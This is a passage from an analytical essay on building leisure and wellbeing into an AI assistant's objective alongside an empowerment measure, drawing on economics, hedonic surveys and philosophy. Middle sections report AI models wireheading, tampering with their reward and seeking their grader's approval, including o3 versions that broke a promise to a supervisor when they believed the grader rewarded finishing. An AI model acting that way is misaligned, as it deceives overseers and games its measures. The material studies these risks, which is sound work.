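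$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} f\left(\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t)\right) \approx f\left(\sum_t \gamma^t V(s_t)\right)$$

$V$ is what the person values and $f$ is the process that turns a score into a plan. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, planning for power should lead to nearly the same actions as planning for the person's real values. Cannell thought this was true for a wide class of values, though he accepted that it fails for some, such as those of someone who wants to die.

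He justifies the short-term half by arguing that near-term values are much easier to model. Values change, so a model's errors grow the further ahead it predicts, and a model that is right about this evening could be badly wrong about the person's life in thirty years.

Cannell described the split in words. One way to write it is

$$\text{score} = \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \hat{V}(s_t) + \mathfrak{E}(s_T)$$

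where $T$ is the cutoff and $\hat{V}$ is the learned model of what the person values. If $\hat{V}$ is simply the person's ratings, this is close to the weighted sum, except that enjoyment counts only before the cutoff. It needs a $\lambda$ as well, because the dinner's benefit comes before the cutoff and its cost comes after. With the whole of Thursday inside the cutoff and no discounting, the dinner again wins when $\lambda$ is above 1/8.

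Moving the cutoff can change what the assistant chooses. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, the cutoff is two days ahead and enrolment for the course closes on Monday. On Monday, Thursday lies beyond the cutoff, so its enjoyment adds nothing to the score and the assistant enrols the person to gain the extra bit. By Thursday the dinner is within the cutoff and scores 0.6 bits higher than the class, so the assistant suggests skipping the class it booked three days earlier. If the restaurant required a deposit on Monday, the table may be gone too. A short cutoff would most undervalue leisure that needs planning, such as a holiday or a reunion.

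Zhao anticipated this kind of problem, warning that any fixed cutoff creates odd cases on either side of it and that an adaptive cutoff would be hard to build. Reducing the weight on learned values smoothly as events get further away might soften the reversal, but a far-off holiday would still count for less than the same holiday next week. A cutoff of a year or more would cover most leisure, but it would mean relying on the learned model beyond the near term, which Cannell wanted to avoid.

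### What economists found about ranking menus

Economists have for decades studied a simpler related problem, which is how to rank menus (sets of options from which a person will choose one) when both having a choice and the thing chosen matter. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) surveys the results. Most consist of a list of axioms, or conditions any sensible ranking should meet, and a proof that only one rule meets them all.

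Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank menus purely by freedom of choice. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* they proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves any choice.
- Adding a second item to a single-item menu increases freedom.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

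They also required the ranking to be *transitive*: if menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The only ranking that satisfies all these requirements is the one that ranks menus by their number of items.

For example, {dinner} and {film} offer equal freedom by the first axiom. Adding a walk to both keeps them equal, so {dinner, walk} offers as much freedom as {film, walk}. Similar steps show that any two menus of the same size offer equal freedom. {dinner, film} offers more freedom than {dinner}, and adding a walk to both preserves that order, so a menu of three items offers more freedom than a menu of two.

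Pattanaik and Xu called the rule naive, and they seem to have meant the result partly as a warning. When outcomes are predictable, empowerment is the logarithm of the same option count, so it ranks menus in the same order and satisfies the same axioms. Anyone who finds the option count absurd must therefore reject at least one of those axioms.

The theorem gives only an order, but a weighted sum also needs distances. Counting end states directly fits the axioms as well as taking the logarithm does. If the person in the Thursday case had ten decisions open instead of five, the course would still add one bit and the threshold would stay at 1/8 bit per point-hour. With a direct count, the course's gain would grow from 32 end states to 1,024, and the threshold from 4 end states per point-hour to 128. The logarithm seems better for leisure, because with a direct count people with many options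 would have to enjoy a dinner far more than others would before it counted.

Critics usually target the first axiom. Amartya Sen's example compares a person who can get home only by hopping on one leg with one who can get home only by walking normally. Neither has a choice, but Sen thought it absurd to call them equally free. Barberà and colleagues also report a theorem by Peter Jones and Robert Sugden about pointless options. An item is significant if some reasonable person would choose it over everything else on the menu. Jones and Sugden wanted significant additions to increase freedom, insignificant ones to leave it unchanged, and all single-item menus to stay equal. No transitive ranking can meet all three conditions if there are two items that every reasonable person would rank the same way.

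To prove this, suppose every reasonable person prefers dinner with friends to an evening in a car park. Adding the dinner to {car park} increases freedom, while adding the car park to {dinner} changes nothing. So {dinner, car park} ranks above {car park} but ties with {dinner}. This means {dinner} ranks above {car park}, which contradicts the assumption that they tie. A designer who wants an option count to ignore options like the car park must therefore accept that some single-item menus are better than others, so the count already depends on judgments about what people want.

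### Rules that use both the count and the best item

Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, ranked menus by the person's preferences as well as by freedom. The rules they derived include the two forms of strict priority. One compares the best item on each menu and uses the option count to break ties, and the other compares the counts first and uses the best item to break ties. The table lists the main axioms, as Barberà and colleagues state them.

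| Axiom | Best item first | Count first |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an item worse than the best on both menus doesn't change their order | Yes | Yes |
| If two-item menus share the same best item, the quality of the other item doesn't matter | Yes | Yes |
| The best item alone beats a menu of all the others | Yes | No |
| Two items beat any single item, even a better one | No | Yes |

(Each proof also needs one mild condition about very small menus.)

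A designer would have to choose between the last two rows. Would the person rather have dinner with friends and no alternative, or a choice between a film and a book, both of which they like less than the dinner? Most people would probably say that it depends on how much less, and neither axiom allows that answer. This is a good reason to doubt that strict priority is the way to protect leisure, whichever term comes first.

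Dutta and Arunava Sen (1996), in *Ranking opportunity sets and Arrow impossibility theorems*, explain where such all-or-nothing rules come from. They treat the count and the best item as two voters whose rankings have to be combined into one. Kenneth Arrow had proved that, under some apparently mild conditions, the only consistent way to combine rankings is to let one voter decide everything. The equivalent here is to give strict priority to either the count or the best item.

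Dutta and Sen also derived a rule that allows trade-offs. A menu's score is

$$\lambda_1 \times (\text{items in the world no better than its best item}) + \lambda_2 \times (\text{items on the menu})$$

Suppose there are ten possible evenings. Dinner is the best, so it scores 10 on the first count, and a film is seventh from the bottom, so it scores 7. Dinner alone gets $10\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$. A menu of the film and two worse evenings gets $7\lambda_1 + 3\lambda_2$. With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the three-item menu scores 6.5 and dinner alone scores 6.

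But if the designer adds two more evenings to the world's list, both better than the film and worse than the dinner, dinner alone rises to 7 and wins, even if the person has access to neither new evening. So a rule that uses only rankings can still trade freedom against quality, but the rate depends on what else the designer listed, much as $\lambda$ depended on the survey's scale. Ratings of how evenings feel are imperfect, but they don't change when the list gets longer.

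### When freedom and preference conflict

Nicolas Gravel's results seem to pose a more serious problem, because they suggest that valuing both freedom and the thing chosen leads to contradiction. In a 1994 working paper, *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, Gravel examined Amartya Sen's idea of using preferences to supplement a ranking by freedom and showed that the combined ranking is transitive only if the person's preferences already agree with every judgment about freedom.

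This constructed example shows how transitivity can fail. Suppose one menu offers more freedom than another only if it contains everything on the other and more, and all other pairs of menus are compared by their best items. A person likes dinner and a concert equally, and prefers both to a car park. {dinner, car park} beats {dinner} because it contains dinner and one more item. But both menus tie with {concert}, because they share no items with it and their best item, dinner, is as good as the concert.

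This is milder than the circle of evenings above, since no menu both beats and loses to another through a chain of strict wins. According to Gravel's abstract, this weaker consistency, called quasi-transitivity, needs no further assumption. Gravel's 1998 article of the same name covers preferences over pairs, each a menu and the item the person picks from it. There too, a transitive ranking of the kind Gravel considers can exist only if freedom has no importance of its own.

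The weighted sum avoids this impossibility because Gravel compares freedom only when one menu contains the other. Barberà and colleagues call that assumption highly restrictive and consider the impossibility less serious than it looks. An option count can compare any two menus, and adding a multiple of $W$ still gives each plan a single number, so the resulting ranking is always transitive. The results matter more to a designer who distrusts counting and accepts only the safest judgments about freedom, since that caution creates the inconsistency.

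Barberà and colleagues also describe a theorem by David Kreps that removes the need for the exchange rate $\lambda$. In Kreps's model, options matter only because people don't yet know what they will want. He proved that a ranking of menus can be written as the enjoyment of each menu's best item, averaged over possible future tastes, if adding items never makes a menu worse and the ranking meets one further condition about ties. Options and enjoyment then share a unit, but the designer has to supply the probability of each taste.

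## The hedonic version: rewarding how time feels

A designer who accepts the hedonic account of wellbeing could add net affect to the objective or subtract the U-index from it. A simple assistant would probably raise the score as intended, by arranging more dinners with friends, but a more capable one would search more widely and find other ways to raise it further.

### Where the gains are

Better leisure and company raise the score, but only a little. The hypothetical day built from the Texas ratings had an average net affect of 3.07. If the person spent all their television and housework time with friends instead, the average would rise to 3.21. Even spending 16 hours a day with friends would bring it to only 4.15 on a scale that goes up to 6, assuming the person enjoyed every hour equally.

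An assistant could also raise the score by getting people to drop work they find tiring but value. Loewenstein (2009) points out in *That Which Makes Life Worthwhile* that looking after an adult, such as an ageing parent, has the worst U-index of any activity in the Princeton survey, at 33.8% compared with 18.6% for all activities together. Education is close behind at 32.3%. An assistant could therefore improve a woman's score by suggesting that she visit her sick father less often. Child care did badly in the Texas survey but better than average in the Princeton survey, so whether the assistant would also cut her time with her children depends on which survey it uses.

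Passive entertainment is easier to supply than company. Television's U-index is about average but well below the 26.9% for paid work, and people can watch at any hour, whether or not their friends are free. An assistant with either score would also steer people towards more cheerful viewing than they would choose themselves. Hurst notes that people go to films such as *Schindler's List* expecting to feel sad, and admits to being more sad than happy while watching the Miami Dolphins, a football team that won one game and lost fifteen that year.

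A system could also leave a person's circumstances alone and lower what they hope for. Loewenstein describes a study of 71 patients whose bowels emptied into a bag after surgery. Over six months, patients whose operation was permanent became steadily happier. Those who might one day have it reversed became less happy on one measure and stayed about the same on the other, perhaps because hope kept them from adjusting. The study measured life satisfaction rather than feelings during the day, but moods seem to adapt too. Riis and colleagues (2005) found that dialysis patients reported about the same average mood through the day as a comparison group.

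Drugs or direct brain stimulation could achieve far more. Loewenstein observes that the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which keeps people cheerful with the drug soma, would get an almost perfect U-index, though Huxley meant that society as a warning. Anything that held a person at 6 all day would add 46.8 point-hours to the hypothetical day, compared with 2.2 from replacing television and housework with time with friends.

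The assistant could also change the ratings without making the person's life better. It might ask for them just after good news, or put the question about happiness first, which raised the ratings in the Princeton survey. Because the DRM covers the previous day, an assistant that knew a questionnaire was due on Tuesday could move Monday's chores to Wednesday.

### What an option count would block

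An accompanying option count responds only to what the person could still do, so it opposes some of these routes and not others.

| Route | Does an option count oppose it? |
|---|---|
| More time with friends | Only if it crowds out something that opens options |
| Less care for children or parents | Usually not, because it frees time |
| Less study or paid work | Yes, through lost qualifications and income |
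| Passive entertainment | Slightly, as skills and contacts lapse |
| Persuading someone to expect less | No, because they could still do as much |
| Making a loss permanent so that they adjust | Yes |
| Sedation | Yes |
| A mood drug that leaves abilities intact | No |
| Changing the ratings | No |

Care for children and parents is the most worrying case, since both the empowerment term and the wellbeing term may favour less of it. Passive entertainment reduces empowerment little because a person on a sofa can still get up and leave. Effective empowerment would penalise watching television every evening more strongly, but it would penalise any fixed habit in the same way, including a weekly dinner.

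In a weighted sum, even a route that destroys every option can win. The person in the constructed Thursday case had at most 6 bits to lose. Thirty days at a constant 6 would add about 1,400 point-hours, so the option count prevents this only if

$$\lambda < \frac{6}{1400} \approx 0.004 \text{ bits per point-hour}$$

But the dinner beat the bookkeeping course only when $\lambda$ was above 0.125, and no value of $\lambda$ allows the dinner while ruling out the drug. Scoring the options every week for four weeks doesn't help, because it raises both limits on $\lambda$ fourfold.

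A floor works better here, because an assistant that must leave the person with at least 5 bits of empowerment cannot sedate them into helplessness. The floor would still permit a drug that lifted mood without reducing what the person could do. That is the right result for a successful depression treatment, but the floor would also permit a mild dose of soma.

### Changing the feeling or changing the report

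A system is *wireheading* when it manipulates the measurement of its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes this from ordinary *reward hacking*, in which the measure works as designed but captures the goal badly. Designers can address reward hacking with a better measure, but to address wireheading they need to keep the measurement out of the system's control.

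By that definition, soma is not wireheading, because people who take it really do feel better and net affect records this correctly. If the result is bad, the designer chose the wrong thing to measure. But timing the questionnaire to catch people in a good mood is wireheading.

A wellbeing score is hard to keep out of an assistant's control because it comes from a person the assistant may talk to all day. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) notes that a system whose reward comes from human feedback has an incentive to wirehead by changing the human. Separate software could collect ratings at random moments, which would stop the assistant from choosing when to ask but not from influencing how the person thinks about their day.

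An experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) suggests that capping the wellbeing term, so that the system gains nothing beyond a certain level, is not enough to keep an assistant from tampering with its reward when it has the means. The experiment gave simulated agents a bounded reward of this general kind and a puzzle in which they needed a key to get through a door. Agents that could not tamper with their reward solved the puzzle in 71 of 80 runs, compared with 2 of 80 when tampering was one of the available actions. Because the experimenters supplied the means of tampering, the result doesn't show how often an assistant would find one by itself.

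### Evidence that trained systems please their graders

A system trained by trial and error may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever earns a good mark. The two look identical as long as the marks are right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what language models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their work in training:

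1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

If $R$ is how often a copy does a particular thing, the pull of the grader is

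$$R(\text{grader for, leadership against}) - R(\text{grader against, leadership for})$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents described each party's preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They started with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew as training went on, while the outcomes of conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little.

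They then tested whether the model would choose honesty or finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its assignment only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
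| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. So the large change came from its belief that the grader rewards honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests showed a similar pattern. On one style choice, the grader's average pull was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

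These results apply most directly to an assistant trained on people's own ratings. It might learn to raise the ratings on the evening questionnaire even when doing so didn't make the person feel better. A person's answers are probably easier to influence than most coding tests. But a personal assistant would get perhaps one set of ratings a day from each person, far fewer than the scores a coding model gets in training, so it would have less opportunity to learn this behavior.

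The evidence is also narrow. The growth over training comes from a single run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The results have little bearing on an assistant that never learns from ratings and looks activities up in a fixed table of survey scores. Flattery can't raise those scores, but the assistant would still recommend fewer visits to a sick father.

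A developer could adapt the method to check for this problem. One copy of the assistant would learn from documents that its score comes from a bedtime questionnaire, and a second copy would learn that its score comes from random prompts during the day. If only the first copy became unusually complimentary at bedtime, it would be aiming at the score.

### What feelings leave out

Loewenstein's main objection, which applies even if the ratings are perfectly honest, is that much of what makes life worthwhile is not how it feels from moment to moment. Loewenstein spent a Thanksgiving helping to care for his father-in-law, whose health was failing. Those days would have scored very badly, but they expressed the family's love for him. Loewenstein's father was hungry enough to eat worms in a wartime prison camp, yet he called his time there the peak experience of his life.

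Loewenstein groups what is missing under meaning, wisdom, values and capabilities (what a person is able to do and be). Education, an example of wisdom, scores poorly on the U-index. Yet a programme for older people at Loewenstein's university had a waiting list half as long as its list of active participants, few of whom could expect to earn more as a result. The bowel patients show why capabilities matter. People who have adapted to such conditions still say they would make large sacrifices to be healthy again, so their good mood doesn't mean they lost nothing.

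Adding up time may also undervalue rare events. French people take about 21 more days of holiday a year than Americans. Even if the U-index were 10 percentage points lower on each of those days, the yearly figure would fall by only 0.58 points. Loewenstein considers that far too small for such a large difference in people's lives. A hedonist can reply that three weeks are only 6% of a year, but people seem to value a holiday partly for its best moments and for what they remember.

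White and Dolan, in *Accounting for the richness of daily activities* (2009), tested whether a diary could pick up some of what feelings miss. They asked 625 members of a German internet panel to complete a version of the DRM with two scores for each episode:

- **Pleasure** was the average of two good feelings (happy and relaxed) minus the average of four bad ones.
- **Reward** was the average of six other ratings, including how focused and competent the person felt, and whether the activity was worthwhile, useful to others or a help with important goals.

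The analysis covers 3,057 episodes in which people reported only one activity. The table compares other activities with time spent with children, and "similar" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Activity | Pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Lower | Higher |
| Housework | Lower | Lower |
| Cooking | Similar | Similar |
| Commuting, shopping | Similar | Lower |
| Television, resting, eating | Higher | Lower |
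| Socializing, reading, physical activity | Higher | Similar |

*Maybe having kids is a good idea after all* (Jarrett, 2009) summarizes a ranking of 18 activities by reward and pleasure. Work ranked first for reward. Time with children was not far behind, but ranked only in the middle for pleasure. The type of activity explained 23% of the variation in reward but only 7% in pleasure, so reward separates activities more sharply.

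White and Dolan also asked how satisfied people were with each episode overall. Pleasure alone explained 39% of the variation in their answers, and adding reward explained another 7%. This supports including reward, but it also suggests that people judge an episode mostly by how it felt. White and Dolan acknowledge that people may call an unpleasant activity rewarding to justify the time they spent on it.

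A wellbeing term that included reward would give an assistant less reason to cut time with children. But it would also favour work, and if reward had a large enough weight, the assistant might fill free evenings with overtime. Dinner with friends should do fairly well either way, since socializing scored above average on both scales.

In *Rejoinder*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues reply to Loewenstein that they never set out to measure every aspect of wellbeing. They accept that their scores omit a sense of meaning, though they suspect that people who feel fulfilled will usually feel better too. They add that surveys could ask whether people considered an activity meaningful or a waste of time, which is close to Loewenstein's proposal. This is a fair defence of the survey, but it doesn't help a designer who uses net affect as the whole wellbeing term, because an assistant will sacrifice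 whatever the term leaves out.

A committed hedonist would go further than the rejoinder and deny that anything is missing. Suppose a daughter would feel better overall if she stopped visiting her father, even after counting possible years of guilt. The hedonist can say that visiting him is right but not best for *her*, because morality and a person's own welfare are separate matters. That position is consistent, but it doesn't solve the problem here, because an assistant that aims only to raise her welfare would tell her to stay at home.

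### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument against hedonism. Nozick imagines a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They would not know the experiences weren't real. If only feelings mattered, they should plug in for life. Nozick thought most people would refuse because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

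Most people do refuse, but later experiments suggest they do so partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked participants to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave it. When told that their real life was in a high-security prison, 87% chose to stay, compared with 46% when told nothing about their real life and about half when told that they were really a rich artist in Monaco.

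Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of participants refused Nozick's original offer. When participants judged what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, they were split almost evenly. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people were much more willing to take a pill that produced the same pleasant experiences than to enter a machine, so some of the resistance may be to tanks and electrodes.

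These experiments weaken Nozick's argument against hedonism, since an attachment to one's present life doesn't show that something besides feelings is good for people. But they don't justify an assistant in assuming that hedonism is true. People still disagree about the machine when status quo bias is reduced, and an assistant that maximized net affect would choose it for all of them.

### Less misery instead of more pleasure

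A designer worried about soma could use the U-index and reward the assistant only for reducing unpleasant time. The Princeton average of 18.6% is about three hours of a 16-hour day. Once those hours were tolerable, the assistant would have no reason to make a contented person ecstatic. It would also work on the problems people most agree are worth solving, such as pain and depression.

This version gives leisure very little credit. On the Texas figures, four hours with friends contain about five fewer minutes of unpleasant time than four hours of television. On net affect, the evening with friends is ahead by 2 point-hours. The U-index would also penalize a difficult hike or a tense football match, even if the best moments more than made up for the rest. Loewenstein cites the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who warned that societies spend too much on bland comfort and too little on pleasures that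 involve challenge and risk.

The U-index also doesn't reliably direct help to the worst suffering. Loewenstein points out that raising an electric shock from 10 volts to 110 would not change the index, while making the shock last 10% longer would add 10% to its contribution. Similarly, an assistant would get no reward for finding a nurse who made caring for a parent much less distressing if the time remained unpleasant overall. Measuring the intensity of bad feelings would fix this, but would again require comparing numbers on people's rating scales.

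The U-index also covers only waking hours, so an assistant could lower it by getting someone to sleep through a bad afternoon. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart made a more drastic version of this objection, arguing that a ruler who cared only about minimizing suffering should destroy humanity painlessly. Using total net affect avoids Smart's conclusion as long as life is pleasant on balance, because a good afternoon adds to the total while sleep adds nothing.

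Krueger and colleagues offer the U-index as a way to find situations that deserve a closer look, and would not expect governments to make minimizing it a goal. An assistant could use it the same way, asking what is wrong if someone's unpleasant time rises from 15% to 30%. If the person has started caring for a dying parent, they may want help with the shopping but no change to the hours they spend at the bedside.

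## The objective-list version: naming play and friendship as goods

On an objective-list account, some things are good for people in themselves, and pleasure is at most one of them. An objective-list term could therefore give a daughter credit for visiting her sick father even though the visits make her sad. A designer who wants leisure to count can put play and friendship on the list, choose a measurable proxy for each, and add the result to the option count.

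### Lists with and without play

Martha Nussbaum's ten-item list is the best-known one that names play. London and Heidari (2023) use it in *Beneficent Intelligence* in their account of when an AI system really helps someone. John Finnis also makes play part of welfare in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). As Ridge (2021) explains in *Games and the Good Life*, such theories typically hold that people do well by fulfilling their human nature and that play is an essential part of that nature.

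Other defenders of objective lists leave play out. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) proposes six goods, and *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice, 2013) gives five examples.

| List | Goods | Play | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nussbaum | Life; health; bodily integrity; sensing, imagining and thinking; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; control over one's surroundings | Yes | As affiliation |
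| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue | No | Yes |
| Rice | Loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement, pleasure | No | As loving relationships |

Fletcher suggests testing a candidate for the list by imagining two people who have exactly the same goods, then giving one of them some of the candidate. If that person seems better off, the candidate may belong on the list, unless something already there explains the difference. Fletcher thinks knowledge might fail this last condition, because it seems good for people mainly when it is an achievement or an exercise of virtue.

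He doesn't run the test on play, and the result isn't obvious. Suppose two sisters have equally good friendships, equal pleasure and equal achievements, but one gets more of these goods from playing cards. If she seems no better off than her sister, play matters only through the other goods, and a term that also listed play would count the same afternoon of cards twice.

### What games might add

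A case for listing play separately has to find something in it besides pleasure and company. Philosophers have looked hardest at games. Suits (2014), in *The Grasshopper*, a book first published in 1978, defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The definition has three parts:

- The player pursues a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a ball into a hole.
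- The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand.
- The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible.

A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine meets the first two conditions but not the third, so he isn't playing.

Games are therefore an awkward case for a measure that counts options. A cable car to the summit adds to what a climber could do, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment has a reason to favor building one but no reason to favor the climb itself.

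Suits also argues that play would keep its value in a world without need. He imagines a utopia where people have every material good they want and computers already hold all knowledge. Farming and research would be pointless there, because people do them to get something they lack. Games would still be worth playing, since players create the obstacles themselves. Suits concludes that playing games is the supreme good, and he sides with Aesop's grasshopper, who played all summer, against the ant.

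The conclusion goes too far, because people in utopia would presumably still want friends. But the thought experiment separates play from its by-products. In Suits's utopia, the fitness and contacts that football brings would give people almost no new options, so an option count would assign football almost no value in the place where Suits thinks games matter most.

Thomas Hurka gives a more modest account in *Games and the Good*, a pair of papers in which he and Tasioulas disagree. Hurka argues that difficult activities are good in themselves, and that loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good. Someone who plays chess for its own sake has both goods.

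To show how difficulty could add value, Hurka gives each goal a person achieves one unit, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it. In a constructed example, a host cooks two courses for friends, and each course involves mastering two techniques. The four techniques get 1 unit each, the two courses 3 each and the finished dinner 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated errands would total only 7. If an assistant ordered the food instead, the host would achieve only one goal, worth 1 unit. Help that saves effort can therefore remove most of this kind of good, although it usually increases the number of options a person has.

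On Hurka's view, play would not appear on a list of basic goods, because its value comes from achievement and the love of achievement. He also defends only good games, which excludes rock, paper, scissors. An assistant that followed his view would favour chess over bingo and place little value on an idle afternoon.

Tasioulas instead makes play the primary good in games. Ridge reports that Tasioulas's examples include a pensioner's weekly bingo and factory workers kicking a ball about at lunchtime, neither of which has much to do with achievement. Tasioulas also imagines Joe, who counts blades of grass by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day, and gets through ten times as many lawns a year as an amateur would. Joe's feat is difficult and he does it for its own sake, yet it seems worthless. It would seem more like a real achievement if Joe did it for enjoyment a few days a year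 and competed at an annual festival.

The example is a good reason not to reward difficulty alone, since an assistant that did so would find Joe more lawns. Ridge thinks play sometimes gives an achievement its point, as beauty or usefulness can. He defines play as unscripted activity done for the fun of it. This definition fits leisure better than Hurka's does, but an assistant using it can't tell whether an hour was play without knowing whether the person had fun. The designer would need something like the diary ratings again, at least to decide which hours count.

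### From a list to a score

To turn a list into a number, a designer has to choose the goods, an indicator for each, the level that earns full credit, and the weights. One simple form is

$$W = \sum_k w_k \min\!\left(\frac{h_k}{m_k},\, 1\right)$$

where $h_k$ is the number of hours that count towards good $k$, $m_k$ is the number that earns full credit, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1.

In the first of two hypothetical weeks, a person has a four-hour dinner with friends, plays board games with them for another four hours, and spends two hours restoring a boat. Work messages interrupt one hour of the games, so only three hours count as play. In the second week, the same person plays a computer game alone for six hours, has a two-hour lunch with a friend, and works on the boat for four hours.

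| Good | Indicator | Hours for full credit | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Uninterrupted hours of play | 6 | 3 hours: 0.5 | 6 hours: 1 |
| Friendship | Hours with friends | 8 | 8 hours: 1 | 2 hours: 0.25 |
| Achievement | Hours on a difficult project | 5 | 2 hours: 0.4 | 4 hours: 0.8 |

With equal weights, the second week wins:

$$\frac{0.5 + 1 + 0.4}{3} = 0.63 \qquad \frac{1 + 0.25 + 0.8}{3} = 0.68$$

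If friendship counts twice as much as each of the others, the first week wins:

$$0.125 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.725 \qquad 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.2 = 0.575$$

Both weightings seem reasonable. With play and achievement weighted equally, the order changes once friendship's share rises above 37.5%, just over the third it gets under equal weights. Fletcher deliberately leaves open how much each good matters and whether a good life needs some of each.

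The result also depends on whether the same hour can count toward two goods, which a designer might decide without noticing. The three uninterrupted hours of board games counted as both play and friendship. If they could count only as play, the first week would have five hours of friendship, its score with friendship doubled would fall to about 0.54, and the second week would score higher under both weightings.

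The indicators also have problems. Counting hours with friends measures company rather than friendship, since someone can spend hours with people they no longer like. Fletcher's account of friendship requires affection, which a calendar doesn't record. Better indicators would need closer monitoring, for example of who is in the room and how often the phone goes off. London and Heidari describe an older person whose relative installs a monitoring device for safety, although the older person cares more about privacy. A system that monitored people's leisure in order to score it could also give their privacy too little weight.

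London and Heidari avoid weights. They object to putting a whole life on one scale, partly because this assumes that any part of it can be traded for another. They keep a separate value for each of a person's goals, and one way of living beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. If the person's goals were the three goods in the table, neither week would beat the other. That seems an honest answer, but it gives an assistant no basis for recommending either week.

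### Being able to play and playing

The list so far counts play that happens. Nussbaum's list is concerned with whether people are free to play, and it relies on a distinction she shares with the economist Amartya Sen. A *functioning* is something a person is or does, such as being well rested or playing chess. A *capability* is the real freedom to achieve it. Two people might both work every evening, one because they love the job and the other because they can't afford to stop. Neither plays, but only the second lacks the capability. London and Heidari see the first case as a choice to respect and the second as a moral failure.

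They write a way of living as $b = f(x; s, c)$. Here $x$ is what the person has, $c$ is what they are like, $s$ is the society around them, and $f$ is how they use what they have. A free evening and a chess set produce a game only for someone who knows the rules and has an opponent. The set $Q$ contains every way of living open to the person, and the part of it that meets all the basic minimums is

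$$Q^{*} = \{\, b \in Q : r(b) \succeq \theta \,\}$$

where $r(b)$ rates a way of living on each of the ten capabilities and $\theta$ lists the minimums. An AI system must never leave $Q^*$ empty. A single way of living has to meet all the minimums together. If a night-shift worker could get enough sleep or see enough of their friends, but never both, their $Q^*$ is empty, even though an option count would include both possibilities.

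This requirement protects leisure from an employer or an assistant that would make it impossible, but it doesn't give credit for leisure itself. Suppose an assistant fills a person's five free evenings with courses, and the person could refuse any of them but never does. A life with enough play was available all month, so the month gets full credit for the capability to play even though the person never played. If the assistant had suggested football on Tuesdays and the person had gone, the credit would be the same. London and Heidari intend their account to work this way, since they state that their criteria apply before a person chooses how to live and not afterwards.

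For the same reason, an option count can include the capability to play, as it could Thursday's dinner, but not actual play. By Friday the person has either played or not, and that fact is the same in every future still open to them, so it cannot add to the number of futures.

The capability reading still improves on a plain count of options because it considers which options matter. London and Heidari's example of a trivial benefit is a smart speaker that lets someone play music without picking up a phone. The speaker adds an option, but for many people it doesn't improve their basic capabilities or help them live the life they want.

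Their second condition protects individual tastes. For each of the best lives open to a person beforehand, the system must leave one that is at least as good by that person's own values. If fishing is part of what makes someone's life good, moving them to a city without water could break this condition. But someone who fishes only to feel close to nature might do as well with a park.

A designer who wants to credit leisure and also respect choice could count hours of play only when the person had a real alternative. Games at a compulsory office party would then not count. But this approach again requires the indicators and weights that the capability reading avoided.

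### Who writes the list

Heitzig and Potham object that London and Heidari's approach requires an AI system to have a deep semantic understanding of the world, so that it grasps what situations mean to people as well as how one state leads to another. They add that the list of basic capabilities is hard to compile. Their own measure of power also draws on Sen, but it counts the goals a person could attain without singling any out.

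London and Heidari can reply that they never proposed to automate their account. They offer it as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and warn that building it into software would raise serious ethical and technical problems. So the objection applies to a designer who wants to use the list as an objective. In the earlier version of their measure, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a few parts of their rival model, such as people's habits and the norms they follow, also depend on meaning.

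The need for semantic understanding is also less of an obstacle than it was. A current language model can easily tell a chess club from a tax appointment. It would have more trouble with Hurka's example of a golfer who plays purely for money, because the calendar entries look the same as an amateur's. Compiling the list of goods is no easier than before, as the disagreement over play shows.

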